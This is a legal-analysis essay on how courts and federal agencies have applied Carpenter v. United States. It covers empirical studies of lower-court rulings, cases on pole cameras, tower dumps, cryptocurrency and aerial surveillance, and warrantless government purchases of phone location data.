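A phone regularly connects to nearby cell sites, even when nobody is using it, and each connection leaves a time-stamped record called cell-site location information (CSLI). After police arrested four men for robbing stores around Detroit, one of them gave the FBI his accomplices' phone numbers. Prosecutors then got court orders for Timothy Carpenter's CSLI under the Stored Communications Act, which requires less than probable cause. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Carpenter v. U.S* (2018) reports that one carrier produced 127 days of records and another produced two, totaling 12,898 location points. Each point placed the phone in a wedge-shaped area of between an eighth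 of a square mile and four square miles.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, declined to extend *Miller* and *Smith* to these records. He gave several reasons:

- The records provide an "intimate window" into a person's life, including family, political and religious ties.
- Police can use them to go back in time and retrace the movements of someone they did not suspect at the time.
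- Carriers log everyone's phone, and police can get the records cheaply.
- People cannot really avoid carrying a phone, and the phone creates the records without any action by its owner. Roberts therefore thought that people do not "share" their location voluntarily.

The Court held in *Miller* that customers lose protection even when they expect a bank to use their information only for a limited purpose, and it made no exception for records that reveal a lot about a person. In Re's terms, *Carpenter* probably narrowed *Miller*, although Roberts described the decision as a refusal to extend *Miller*.

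### What the Court left open

The Court held that accessing seven days of cell-site location information is a search, and it declined to say whether police could get a shorter period without a warrant. The seven-day figure seems to have come from the prosecutors' request to the second carrier, which produced only two days of records. The Court did not explain how seven days of records differ from six.

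Roberts also left other matters undecided. He expressed no view on real-time CSLI, which police use to find a phone's current location, or on tower dumps, which list every phone that connected to a cell site during a given period. He did not address other business records that happen to reveal location, or methods used for foreign affairs and national security. But he said more firmly that the Court was not disturbing *Smith* and *Miller* or calling into question "conventional" tools such as security cameras.

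Justice Gorsuch complained in dissent that the majority had given lower courts little more than vague balancing tests and a few examples. Justice Kennedy, also in dissent, saw no good reason to protect cell-site records more than bank records, which can reveal as much.

The Sixth Circuit upheld Carpenter's convictions in 2019, despite the Supreme Court's ruling in his favor, because the FBI had relied on the Stored Communications Act in good faith.

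### Tokson's count of 857 decisions

For *The Aftermath of Carpenter* (2022), Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, collected all 857 federal and state judgments that cited the ruling from June 22, 2018, to March 31, 2021. He coded by hand how each court ruled, which of Roberts's reasons it discussed, and which side each reason favored. He then tested which reasons correlated with which outcomes.

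More than half of the decisions cited *Carpenter* only in passing, and 399 applied it to a dispute. *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception* (Tokson and Gentithes, 2025) breaks down those 399 as follows.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share of 399 |
|---|---|---|
| Good-faith exception, with no ruling on whether there was a search | 144 | 36.1% |
| No search | 143 | 35.8% |
| Search | 74 | 18.5% |
| Other grounds, such as harmless error | 38 | 9.5% |

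Courts that decided whether a search had occurred found one in 74 of 217 cases, about a third. In another 11 cases, a court ruled on the search question and then applied the good-faith exception. Most of the good-faith cases involved historical CSLI that police had obtained without a warrant, which *Carpenter* forbids. The share of good-faith cases should fall as courts finish with older investigations, but *The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts* (Tokson 2021) reports that it was still about 30% in 2020 and 2021.

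State courts found a search in 60.6% of their rulings, compared with 21.9% in federal courts, according to Perkins Coie's *Aftermath of Carpenter*, a law firm's summary of the study. The party of the president who appointed a judge made no difference. Tokson suggests that state judges had less experience with the third-party doctrine and so found it easier to give up. State and federal courts may also have heard different kinds of cases, which would explain part of the gap.

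### Which reasons went with which outcomes?

*The Carpenter Shift* (Mattson 2022), an undergraduate thesis, includes a table of Tokson's results for each reason. The last column shows the number of rulings in which the court assessed that reason and decided the case in line with its assessment.

| Reason | Decisions mentioning it | Rulings in line with it |
|---|---|---|
| How revealing the data are | 93 | 69 of 70 |
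| Amount of data | 116 | 71 of 77 |
| Automatic or voluntary disclosure | 61 | 44 of 46 |
| Whether people can avoid the technology | 36 | 15 of 16 |
| Cost of the surveillance | 34 | 13 of 15 |
| Number of people affected | 15 | No clear pattern in 6 |

Only three of the factors had a statistically significant effect on outcomes. How revealing the data are had the largest effect, followed by how the third party got them and then by their amount. In 38 of the 46 rulings on disclosure, the court found that the person had disclosed the data voluntarily, which helped the government. In three of the six rulings on the number of people affected, the court rejected that number as a factor.

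These figures are less useful for predicting rulings than they look. Judges write their opinions to justify a result, so a judge who has decided against a defendant has a reason to describe the data as unrevealing. Tokson also found that courts often discussed the reasons that influenced them and ignored others that pointed the same way. Of the 217 rulings, 88 discussed none of the six reasons. A defense lawyer can use the table to decide what to argue, but not to predict how a judge will describe the data.

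A count of citing cases has other limits. If police responded to *Carpenter* by getting warrants, the count would mostly miss that success. Defendants who expect to lose on good faith may not challenge a search. The count also gives a trial judge's ruling, which doesn't bind other courts, as much weight as an appeals court's. Most importantly, it cannot show whether the 143 rulings that found no search were wrong. It treats a refusal to protect one short video clip the same as a refusal to protect a month of CSLI.

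Tokson looked for signs of what he calls indirect noncompliance, where a court deliberately misreads a precedent to get the result it wants. He found that 29 of the 217 rulings, or 13.4%, applied a version of the third-party doctrine so strong that it arguably conflicted with *Carpenter*. He also offers a more charitable explanation in *The Aftermath of Carpenter v. United States*, a blog post on the study: judges facing an unfamiliar standard tend to stay with the old one until they get used to the new one. The share of such rulings fell by about five percentage points between 2018 and the end of 2020, which fits that explanation.

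### A wider count of good-faith rulings

Tokson and Michael Gentithes later examined the good-faith exception in Fourth Amendment cases generally. They reviewed 5,531 cases from July 2015, July 2018 and July 2021. Courts ruled on a request to exclude evidence in 1,161 of these cases and applied the exception in 147 of those 1,161, or 12.7%. The comparable rate in the *Carpenter* cases was 38.8%, about three times as high.

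In 44 of the 147 cases, the court did not decide whether the police had violated the Fourth Amendment. Federal appeals courts skipped that question in more than half of their good-faith cases, compared with about a fifth for federal trial courts, even though only the appeals courts can settle the law for other judges.

Tokson and Gentithes argue that this rewards police for adopting new surveillance methods quickly. If officers can point to an old statute that arguably covers a method, prosecutors can use evidence collected before a court requires a warrant. The Supreme Court has assumed that officers who rely on existing law have done nothing that courts need to deter. That assumption is more convincing for an officer who follows a clear precedent than for a department that applies a statute about email to phone tracking.

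### A few hours of tracking

In October 2017 a man robbed or tried to rob seven stores in Indiana and Michigan. During an attempt in Kalamazoo, he put down his gun to stuff cash into a bag, and the clerk pulled the gun behind the counter. Investigators traced the gun to a seller who had sold it to someone called "Rex", and the buyer's phone number led them to Rex Hammond.

In *United States v. Rex Hammond* (2021), the Seventh Circuit held that police did not conduct a search when they tracked Hammond's phone in real time. A detective had asked AT&T for an emergency disclosure of the phone's location. The company sent an update about every fifteen minutes from around 6 p.m. until close to midnight, when officers recognized Hammond's car outside a South Bend hotel. The court treated real-time cell-site location information (CSLI) as an open question and asked whether the facts were closer to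 *Carpenter* or to *Knotts*. It chose *Knotts* because the police had followed Hammond for about six hours on public roads and had not gone back through his past movements. The court also said that people know officers may tail a suspect for a few hours.

This is a real version of the two-hour example given earlier, and the court was free to distinguish *Carpenter* in this way. However, its ruling covers few later cases because the court also relied on the suspect's violent crimes, the limited use of the data, and the officers' probable cause to arrest him. In Horty's model, all of these are part of the winning reason, so the decision does not control a case in which any of them is missing. The Seventh Circuit itself called the holding "narrow and limited to the particular facts".

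Probable cause is an odd reason to include. If having it means that there was no search, the police can skip the warrant whenever they turn out to have had probable cause. The court could instead have treated the robberies as an emergency, which would have excused the lack of a warrant without limiting what counts as a search. It also held in the alternative that the good-faith exception applied, so the result did not depend on the probable cause argument.

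Other courts have disagreed about whether police need a warrant for short periods of cell-site location information (CSLI). *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a student survey of decisions after *Carpenter*, contrasts two New York rulings. In *People v. Edwards*, the judge compared short-term CSLI to "a single snapshot" of someone on the street and held that police could get two days of it without a warrant. In *People v. Simpson*, the judge saw no meaningful difference between three days and seven, and required a warrant.

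Texas's highest criminal court accepted in *Sims v. State* (2019) that real-time tracking could invade privacy, but held that less than three hours of it did not. Washington's Supreme Court rejected distinctions based on duration in *State v. Muhammad* (2019). It held that pinging a phone for its location even once is a search, but that an emergency justified the search in that case.

The survey explains the disagreement by splitting the mosaic theory into two questions. A court can first ask whether a kind of data could reveal the private details of someone's life if police collected enough of it, and then whether police collected enough in the case at hand. *Edwards* began with the amount, while *Simpson* began with the kind of data. Kerr would drop the second question and require a warrant for any fact taken from a kind of record that *Carpenter* covers.

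Kerr's rule is easier for police to follow. An officer who requests records cannot know in advance how much they will reveal, so under a rule based on the amount, the officer learns whether a warrant was necessary only after the search. But Roberts had expressly left the question of short periods open, and a lower court could reasonably decline to answer it. The Supreme Court answered it in *Chatrie* (2026).

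### Cameras that stay in one place

Lower courts have been least willing to limit pole cameras, which police mount on utility poles or buildings to watch a suspect's home. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), federal agents investigating a methamphetamine ring in Mattoon, Illinois, used three cameras for about 18 months. Two were aimed at Travis Tuggle's house, and agents could zoom and tilt them remotely. The Seventh Circuit held that this was not a search. Tuggle had not hidden the front of his house from passersby, and a fixed camera showed only what happened there, while CSLI had shown where Carpenter went. The judges were uneasy about 18 months of recording but did not think it was their job to set a time limit.

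In *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022), the full First Circuit split three to three on whether agents had conducted a search by recording a house in Springfield, Massachusetts, with a pole camera for eight months. The trial judge had relied on *Carpenter* to exclude the footage, and all six appeals judges voted to reverse that order. Three of them found no search, while the other three found one and would have overruled the court's 2009 precedent on pole cameras. Those three still allowed the footage because the agents had relied on that precedent. The case therefore produced no holding on whether the recording was a search.

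In *United States v. Hay* (2024), the Tenth Circuit followed *Tuggle*. Investigators who suspected a Kansas veteran of faking a disability put a camera on the roof of a school across the street from his house and recorded him for 68 days. The court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in what any neighbor could see.

Colorado's Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *People v. Tafoya* (2021). Police had used a pole camera for more than three months to look over a fence into a man's yard. The court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, because nobody passing by would watch a yard continuously for that long. The fence helps explain the different result, since Tuggle had none in front of his house.

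The amount of footage matters in these cases too. *United States v. Trice* (2020) was an easy case for the Sixth Circuit because a hidden camera near an apartment door recorded only four short clips over six hours. Eighteen months of recording is harder to treat the same way. A fixed camera reveals less than cell-site records about where a person travels, but more about who visits, how long they stay and when the house is empty. Cell-site records often could not show which house Carpenter was in. The fact that a camera does not move is a real difference from *Carpenter*, but a court that relies on it still has to explain why watching someone's front door for so long reveals too little to matter.

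### Cryptocurrency accounts

The government has usually won when a person deliberately gave information to a company. Richard Gratkowski paid in Bitcoin for access to a website of child sexual abuse images. Bitcoin transactions appear on a public ledger, the blockchain, which lists addresses instead of names. Agents used an analysis service to identify addresses that the website controlled. They then subpoenaed Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, for the names of customers who had sent Bitcoin to those addresses.

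In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), the Fifth Circuit held that the government did not need a warrant to analyze Bitcoin's public ledger or to get a customer's transaction records from Coinbase. The court found no privacy interest in the ledger because anyone can read it. It compared Coinbase's records to the bank records in *Miller* because they show payments and not a person's every movement. It also reasoned that few people need Bitcoin to take part in modern life, and that a customer has to act to make a payment, whereas a phone logs its location automatically.

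*Gratkowski* involved customers who had paid a particular criminal website. The Internal Revenue Service had made a much broader demand for Coinbase's records in 2016, because only 800 to 900 people a year were reporting Bitcoin gains. After a court fight, Coinbase had to hand over records on more than 14,000 customers, most of whom the agency had no individual reason to suspect. James Harper, a Coinbase customer, sued the agency, arguing that once it could connect his name to his Bitcoin addresses, it could follow his transactions on the public ledger indefinitely.

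The First Circuit rejected Harper's claim in 2024, relying on *Miller*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. Harper's argument is stronger than Gratkowski's, because a bank statement does not let the government trace later payments in a permanent public record. But *Miller* was about financial records held by a financial company, and *Carpenter* had expressly left it in place. An appeals court that ruled for Harper would have come close to overruling *Miller*, which it had no power to do.

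### Internet addresses

An internet protocol (IP) address is a number that identifies an internet connection. An internet provider can usually tell which customer was using an address at a given time. In *United States v. Contreras* (2018), agents investigating child sexual abuse images got an IP address from the messaging app Kik and subpoenaed the provider for the customer's details, which led them to a house in Texas. The Fifth Circuit held that this was an ordinary use of business records under the third-party doctrine. The records gave the agents a name and a home address but did not show anyone's daily movements.

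The First Circuit agreed in *United States v. Hood* (2019), another case about Kik. The defendant argued that IP addresses, like CSLI, can reveal where a person is. The court answered that an IP address is only a string of numbers and that police need the provider's records to connect it to a place. It added that users create the record by choosing to open an app. The Eleventh Circuit ruled the same way in *United States v. Trader* (2020) and noted that the defendant had done nothing to avoid disclosing his IP address.

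These results are easy to defend, because an IP address connected to one account resembles the dialed numbers in *Smith*. The reasoning about voluntary choice is weaker, because apps send IP addresses automatically and nobody can use the internet without one. If opening an app counts as volunteering the address, a court could also say that people volunteer their location when they switch on a phone, an argument Roberts rejected. The courts would have done better to rely on how little the records revealed. A provider's answer about one address reveals far less than a log of every network a phone has joined over several months, and a future defendant facing such a log could distinguish *Contreras* on that ground.

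Tokson has a related objection to asking whether people disclosed their data voluntarily. Dating apps and smart home devices are optional, but they collect some of the most intimate data. Some people, such as those with disabilities, also cannot avoid some technologies that most people can.

### Scooters without named riders

Los Angeles requires companies that rent electric scooters to send the city each scooter's location, including the start, end and route of each trip. The data do not include riders' names. Justin Sanchez, who rented scooters, sued and argued that the city could identify riders from where their trips began and ended.

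In *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting location data from rental scooters was not a search. It reasoned that riders knowingly let the rental company track the scooter. It also distinguished *Carpenter* because the records tracked a scooter used by many riders, while the cell-site location information in *Carpenter* tracked one person everywhere for months.

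The lack of names should not matter much by itself. The records in *Carpenter* tracked a phone, and a scooter trip from the same house to the same office every morning would identify the rider fairly reliably. The better reason to treat scooter data differently is that many people ride each scooter, so an analyst reconstructing one rider's week would have to guess which trips on different scooters belonged to that person.

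In *United States v. Diggs* (2019), a federal judge in Chicago held that police needed a warrant to get more than a month of GPS data from a car dealer, which had put a tracker in a car it sold to the suspect's wife. Although the data were about a vehicle and belonged to a business, the judge thought they revealed a person's movements much as the cell-site location information in *Carpenter* did.

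### Tower dumps

A tower dump is the reverse of the search in *Carpenter*. Police know the place and time of a crime and ask a phone company which phones were nearby. Each person's record is short, but the list may include thousands of people whom nobody suspects. Police sometimes compare dumps from several crimes to find a phone that was near more than one.

In *United States v. Adkinson* (2019), T-Mobile had searched its tower records after robberies of phone stores, including its own, and given the results to the FBI. The Seventh Circuit held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply because T-Mobile had acted as a private party for its own reasons. It added that *Carpenter* had not prohibited tower dumps. Because T-Mobile ran the search on its own initiative, the decision gives little guidance on dumps that police demand.

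Massachusetts's highest court decided a case of that kind in *Commonwealth v. Perry* (2022). Investigators of a series of robberies and a killing had used two warrants to get tower dumps for seven occasions, which gave them data on more than 50,000 people. The court held that this was a search under the state's constitution because records from several days could show a person's movements and associations, even though each dump covered a short time. It still upheld one of the warrants, but it excluded evidence from the other because police had not shown probable cause that the robber had used a phone. It also required judges to set rules for disposing of data about uninvolved people.

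Federal judges began to go further in 2025. A magistrate judge in Mississippi refused to approve four tower dump warrants, relying on an appeals court ruling about geofence warrants, which police use to get similar lists from companies such as Google. In *United States v. Spurlock* (2025), a trial judge in Nevada held that a dump covering 1,686 phones was a search, and that the warrant was invalid because police had no probable cause to search all of those users' data. She still admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception because the law had been unsettled when police got the warrant. A federal judge in New York applied the exception for the same reason in June 2026.

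Opponents of tower dumps object mainly to the number of people affected, so Tokson's finding about that factor is a problem for them. But the courts in his study mostly considered surveillance of one suspect, where it hardly mattered how many other people the same method could reach. In a tower dump, police actually get the other people's records.

### The planes over Baltimore

The most important decision to extend *Carpenter* came three months after the end of Tokson's study. In 2020, Baltimore police began a six-month trial of aerial surveillance with a private contractor. Several planes carried cameras that photographed about 32 square miles once a second. Together, the planes covered around 90% of the city for an estimated twelve hours a day, weather permitting. A private foundation paid for the program.

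The contract limited the image resolution so that each person or vehicle appeared as a single pixel. After a shooting, armed robbery or carjacking, analysts followed the pixels at the scene backward and forward in time to see where the people and vehicles had come from and where they went. They could also track anyone those people met. The contract let analysts combine the images with street cameras and license plate readers.

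Community activists sued to stop the program, but the trial judge refused because he thought it could not follow anyone for long. The planes did not fly at night, so analysts would lose track of a person each evening, and the images showed people only as anonymous dots. A Fourth Circuit panel affirmed, two to one, in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2020).

In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the full Fourth Circuit reversed by eight votes to seven. The city had already ended the aerial surveillance program and deleted most of the images, but it had kept 14.2% of them for about 200 investigations, so the majority held that it could still decide the case. It also held that the activists were likely to win, because police conducted a search when they used the images to track people.

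Chief Judge Gregory wrote for the majority that *Carpenter* "applies squarely". The contract let the company keep images for 45 days, so anyone who became a suspect had in effect been followed for the previous six weeks. Gregory did not think the nightly gaps mattered much, because the data in *Jones* and *Carpenter* had gaps too. Analysts who followed a dot to a house in the evening could also look for someone leaving the same house the next morning.

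Gregory also rejected the argument that the dots were anonymous. The activists had cited a study of 15 months of phone location data from about 1.5 million people, in which four points were enough to single out 95% of them. Gregory thought it made no difference whether such points came from a phone or a plane. This is less certain than he suggested, because a phone's record already connects all the points to one device, while analysts in Baltimore had to connect the dots themselves. But the police were paying for the program because analysts could do that and help identify suspects and witnesses.

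Judge Niemeyer, who dissented, called the decision "the most stunning example of judicial overreach" he had seen in 31 years on the court, according to MSBA's *Maybe City’s Soaring Crime Rates Don’t Justify Constant Aerial Surveillance After All*. The decision did go beyond the facts of *Carpenter*. The city had made the recordings itself, so no phone company was involved and the court did not need to ask whether people had shared their information with a third party. The majority could also have treated the planes as cameras, which Roberts had said *Carpenter* did not call into question.

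The majority nonetheless had better support than Niemeyer acknowledged. Recording a whole city every second is a good example of the "dragnet-type" practices that the Court left undecided in *Knotts*. A plane that photographs everyone to trace some of them later also has little in common with a conventional security camera.

The Seventh Circuit decided *Tuggle* three weeks later. The Baltimore police needed a warrant to trace blurred dots across the city for a few weeks, but agents in Illinois could watch recognizable people at one man's house for a year and a half without a warrant. Each court could distinguish the other's case because only the Baltimore cameras followed people. But the two results are hard to reconcile if *Carpenter* protects people because surveillance reveals their private lives.

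### Were lower courts respecting a narrow ruling?

Judges who declined to extend *Carpenter* can argue that they followed the Supreme Court's instructions. Roberts called the decision narrow, listed what it did not cover, and preserved *Miller* and *Smith*. On this view, the low rate of successful challenges reflects compliance with the decision, and a judge who applied *Carpenter* to every revealing database would be substituting the opinion's broadest language for its holding.

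This defense works best for cryptocurrency accounts and internet addresses. Those records closely resemble the ones in *Miller* and *Smith*, so the courts had precedents to follow. Re's account of narrowing from below also supports the defense. He treats an unclear precedent as leaving lower courts some discretion, and *Carpenter* was unclear about almost everything except historical CSLI.

Obedience to the narrow holding is a weaker explanation where Roberts merely expressed no view, because leaving a question open does not answer it in the government's favor. In *Hammond*, the court properly began by looking to *Knotts* and *Jones* for guidance on real-time tracking, but then added reasons, such as probable cause, that neither case supplies. Obedience alone also does not easily explain the gap between state and federal courts, since both were reading the same opinion. Different facts may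 explain some of the gap, but a narrow holding that clearly dictated results should have produced more agreement.

Pole cameras are the closest case, because Roberts said he was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. A typical security camera is in a shop, where it records everyone who comes in, and police check the footage after a crime. In *Tuggle*, agents chose one man's house and watched it for 18 months. A judge who thinks Roberts's remark covers any camera has to rule for the government, but one who thinks it covers only the usual ways of using cameras still has to decide whether the surveillance in *Tuggle* was a search.

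## Agencies that buy location data instead of seeking a warrant

A government agency can limit a precedent more quietly than a court can. Judges who refused to extend *Carpenter* had to explain why in public opinions, and the losing side could appeal. In an agency, lawyers conclude that the ruling does not cover something the agency wants to do, and employees act on that advice until a court or Congress stops them. *Carpenter* generally requires a warrant when police demand cell-site records from a phone company, but after 2018 several federal agencies relied on such advice to buy phone location data without one.

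In 2019 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, told Senator Ron Wyden that the agencies had stopped collecting historical cell-site and GPS data without a warrant because of *Carpenter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Government Halted Warrantless Cell Data Collection, Wyden Told* (2019). But agencies treated purchases differently because they read *Carpenter* to cover only historical cell-site records, and only when the government compels a company to disclose them, as Just Security's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* explains.

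Re defends lower courts that read an unclear precedent narrowly, and an agency's lawyers could claim the same freedom. But those lawyers advise a client that wants the data, usually with no one arguing the other side, and the people affected may never learn what they decided.

### From a phone app to an agency

The data come from apps that have permission to read a phone's location, such as weather apps and games. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two main ways brokers get it. Some pay developers to include a software development kit, which is code that sends the phone's location to the broker, sometimes even when the app is not open. Others collect it from advertising auctions. When an app has space for an advertisement, potential buyers receive a bid request that may include the phone's coordinates, and they can keep this information even if they lose the auction.

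Each record usually includes the phone's advertising ID, a string of letters and numbers that lets advertisers recognize a phone without knowing its owner's name. Companies called aggregators buy records from many sources and combine them. One large aggregator, Gravy Analytics, sold to businesses, while its subsidiary Venntel sold to government customers. Venntel advertised data covering more than 250 million devices, with over 15 billion location points a day.

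Another company, Babel Street, offered a search tool called Locate X, which reportedly used Venntel's data. A user could draw a boundary on a map, get a list of the phones that entered it during a chosen period, and see where those phones went before and after. Police who wanted a similar list from Google would ask a judge for a geofence warrant.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) signed contracts with Venntel worth more than $2 million in 2019 and 2020, and paid Babel Street nearly $3 million in 2020. The American Civil Liberties Union later sued for records and received a small sample of the location data CBP had bought. The sample contained about 336,000 points, including 113,654 from three days in one part of the Southwest.

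### Three agencies' readings of *Carpenter*

In early 2021 Wyden asked the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) whether it bought location data from phone apps and whether it thought *Carpenter* applied only to data obtained through compulsory legal process. DIA answered yes to both, according to Szymanski, a US Army lawyer. In its answer, dated January 15, 2021, DIA wrote that it "does not construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" for buying or using commercial data for intelligence purposes.

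The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) paid another agency to buy phone location data, which mixed US and foreign phones together. DIA moved the US locations into a separate database. Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans' phone location data* reports that staff needed approval from DIA's general counsel, its oversight office and senior leaders to search this database. Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021) reported that staff had received permission five times in two and a half years.

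DIA's reading has some support in *Carpenter*, because Roberts declined to address collection methods used for foreign affairs and national security. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could not use that argument, since its agents were investigating crimes. They bought a one-year Venntel subscription for $19,872 in September 2017. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA (2021), reviewed the purchase at the request of Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren and reported on February 18, 2021.

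IRS officials told TIGTA that *Carpenter* concerned historical cell-site records, which they called "distinct from the opt-in app data available on the Venntel platform". They reasoned that phone users had volunteered the app data by giving apps permission to collect it. TIGTA pointed out that the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument about cell-site records, and warned that courts might treat app data the same way.

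The IRS said it had last used Venntel in March 2018, three months before *Carpenter*. If so, it could defend its searches without arguing that the ruling did not apply to them. But the subscription ran until September, and the IRS kept no access log, so TIGTA could not check the date. IRS officials had also told Senate staff that they had approval to search the data without a court order, according to *Wyden, Warren Call for Investigation of IRS Location Tracking Surveillance Program* (2020), a press release from Wyden's office. When TIGTA asked for written legal opinions from the agency's lawyers, it learned that there were none.

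Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) did have a written opinion, a two-page memo that the government released with heavy redactions. According to the ACLU's account, which Resch summarizes, ICE argued that *Carpenter* did not cover the purchased data because it carried advertising IDs instead of names or phone numbers. This argument is weak because a phone's regular trips can identify its owner without a name, as with the scooter data in Los Angeles.

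### What the Homeland Security inspector general found

Internal rules might still limit employees when an agency acts on its own reading of the law, but employees don't always follow them. In September 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and the Secret Service had broken the department's privacy rules when they bought and used location data. All three had used the data without the privacy assessments that federal law requires. *DHS Disregards Internal Policies and Avoids Fourth Amendment Protections* (Villegas Bravo, 2024) reports that the Secret Service waited six months for approval and then decided that its operational needs came first.

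CBP ran more than 55,000 searches of purchased location data in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, and ICE ran more than 16,000. Employees shared accounts and passwords, and supervisors did not review the searches. One CBP employee used the data to track coworkers. ICE had skipped the privacy review by classifying the data as anonymous, but the inspector general found that both ICE and CBP had used it to link phones to particular people.

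These findings concern privacy procedures and supervision. They do not settle whether the purchases violated the Fourth Amendment. An agency could correct every fault in the report and keep buying the data without a warrant.

### The 2024 framework for intelligence agencies

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (May 2024) sets common rules for intelligence agencies that buy data. The rules are stricter for "sensitive" data, which includes purchased data with a substantial volume of information that identifies Americans. Smaller amounts also qualify if they reveal such things as a person's religion, health or "pattern of life". Before buying sensitive data, an agency must weigh the data's value against the privacy risks, and the agency's head or a senior delegate must approve the purchase. Later in 2024, ODNI replaced the framework with a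 policy memorandum in largely the same terms.

This definition depends mostly on what the data reveal, so an agency cannot avoid it just by switching from cell-site records to app data. ODNI also rejected the kind of argument ICE had made: its framework treats long-term location data from an American's phone as personally identifiable if an agency could identify the owner by combining the data with other available information. The framework does not bind ICE, however, because ICE is not an intelligence agency.

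The framework leaves the constitutional question to each agency's lawyers, who decide whether the agency has legal authority to buy the data. Just Security criticizes ODNI for not banning purchases of data that agencies would otherwise need a warrant to get. It also notes that agencies must adopt at least one extra safeguard but may choose which one.

### Does buying the data count as a search?

The government's basic argument is that buying data forces nobody to give it up. In *Carpenter*, prosecutors used court orders to make phone companies hand over records, whereas a broker sells willingly. A January 2022 ODNI report said that location data on millions of Americans are "openly for sale to the general public", so intelligence agencies treat them as publicly available. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, argued similarly in March 2026 that if anyone else can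 buy the data, the FBI should be able to buy it to find a child molester or a cartel leader. He compared the data to trash left at the curb, which police may search without a warrant.

Critics answer that paying for information does not make it less private. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal advocacy group, objects that the government avoids the warrant requirement "by writing a big check". Jake Laperruque, who also criticized the border ruling, compares the practice to police paying a landlord $100 for a key to a tenant's home.

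In Horty's model, the sale is a new factor in the government's favor, so a court is not bound by *Carpenter*. Lamond's test is harder for the government to meet because the new fact has to strengthen its case. The sale would do that if it showed that the phone's owner had already given up privacy in the data. But Roberts's main reasons for protecting cell-site records apply equally to location data that an agency buys.

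The case for buying location data without a warrant depends on consent. Venntel told customers that its data were "100 percent opt-in", and CBP wrote in 2024 that its suppliers had verified that people agreed to the sale and use of their data. Wyden (2026), in a letter to the Homeland Security inspector general, called CBP's claim false. He cited the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which had determined that Venntel sold location data without consumers' consent and finalized an order against the company in January 2025. The lack of consent also weakens Cotton's comparison to trash, because people who put out their trash know that someone will take it away, while someone who lets a weather app see their location may not know that a broker will receive it.

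The argument that anyone may buy the data is stronger. According to the FTC, a broker's data reached a private group that used it to track Catholic priests, and one priest had to resign after the group exposed him. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict private buyers, so it may seem odd to bar a detective from buying the same data. But the case also shows how much the data reveals. ODNI's definition of commercially available information also includes data that companies provide for "exclusive government use", which the public cannot buy.

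The government can also cite *Adkinson*, the Seventh Circuit's tower dump case. But T-Mobile had its own reasons for searching its records, whereas a broker hands over data because the agency pays for it.

### Why the question rarely reaches a court

Resch found no court that had directly decided whether the government may buy location data without a warrant. An expert told FedScoop that secrecy is one reason. In May 2021, Senator Wyden asked the Defense Department to release unclassified information about its purchases. The department refused, and cleared the information for release only after he blocked a nominee for director of the National Security Agency.

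To sue in federal court, people who suspect that an agency has bought their data must also have *standing*, which requires a concrete injury of their own. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. Someone suing over purchased location data would have a similar problem, since neither brokers nor agencies notify the people whose phones are in a database. The activists who challenged Baltimore's surveillance planes could show standing more easily, because the program was public and covered nearly the whole city.

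A criminal defendant can challenge a search that produced evidence against them, but only if they know about it. The terms for Locate X reportedly forbid customers from using its data as "the basis for any legal process in any country" or citing it in court documents. Agents can still use the data as a lead and then collect other evidence for trial. TIGTA read the files of the two cases in which the IRS said it had used Venntel and found no mention of phone tracking. It took this as a sign that the data had not helped much, but a defense lawyer would not have learned of the searches from those files.

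If a defendant did find out about the purchase, the prosecution might invoke the good-faith exception, and the court could again leave open whether the purchase was a search. The exception should be harder to invoke when agents relied only on their own lawyers' advice rather than on a statute, court ruling or warrant.

### Purchases and legislation in late 2026

ICE stopped buying location data in 2023 but has reportedly started again. In the fall of 2025, it signed a $2.3 million contract with Penlink for tools that include Webloc, which searches phone locations and tracks devices over time. ICE agreed to brief Wyden's office on February 10, 2026, but canceled the day before. Wyden and dozens of other members of Congress then asked for a second inspector general investigation. They noted that Homeland Security had still not adopted the department-wide policy on location data that the inspector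 general recommended in 2023.

The FBI's current practice is less clear. In March 2023 its director, Christopher Wray, said the bureau had once bought location data derived from internet advertising for a pilot project but no longer did so. Three years later his successor, Kash Patel, told the Senate that "we do purchase commercially available information". Wyden took this as an admission that the FBI was buying location data, but Patel may have been speaking about commercial data in general. At the same hearing, DIA's director would not say whether his agency still bought Americans' location data, only that its purchases were lawful.

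ODNI published its first public report on these purchases in September 2026, with statistics on how much sensitive data the intelligence agencies buy. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should require similar disclosures from federal law enforcement.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that police conducted a search when they obtained two hours of a phone's location history from Google. No agency appears to have announced a new reading of *Carpenter* since then. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026) that the ruling protects historical location data from any phone app. If so, the IRS can no longer argue that app data is different from cell-site records. ICE's argument about advertising IDs is also weaker, because Google at first gave the police in *Chatrie* location data without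 names. But Google was responding to a warrant, so agencies can still argue that buying data is different, and DIA can still argue that intelligence work is different.

Congress could settle the matter by statute. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain sensitive data about Americans, including location data. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 without the Senate passing it.

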